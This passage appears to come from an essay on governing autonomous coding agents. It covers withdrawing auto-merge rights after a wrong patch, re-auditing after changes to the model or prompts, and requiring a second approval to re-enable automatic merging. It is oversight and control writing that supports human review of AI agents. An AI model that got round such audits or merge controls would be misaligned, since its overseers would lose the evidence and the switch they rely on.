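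A company should withdraw an agent's autonomy faster than it grants it. If one automatically merged patch is wrong, the company should pause that kind of merge and recheck the other patches that met the same rule, because the agent may have repeated the mistake. Mao and colleagues complain that people treat a human error as an individual lapse but an AI error as a failure of the whole approach. That reaction is partly justified, since the same model will probably be used on similar code again. But a mistake with unused fields is no reason to stop the agent from proposing other repairs that people review.

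The agent should also return to the trial stage after a change to the model, the prompts, the workflow or the analyser, because the old audit no longer applies. Such changes can be substantial. For example, Sonar's agent used to ignore developers' comments but can now respond to some review comments on GitHub.

Some problems justify returning the agent to an earlier stage even if no patch has proved wrong. If records are missing, or reviewers have started approving patches faster than they can read them, the company no longer has the evidence it relied on when it gave the agent more autonomy. The person responsible for an automatic merging rule should be able to switch it off without asking anyone, but switching it back on should require a second person's approval and a new audit.
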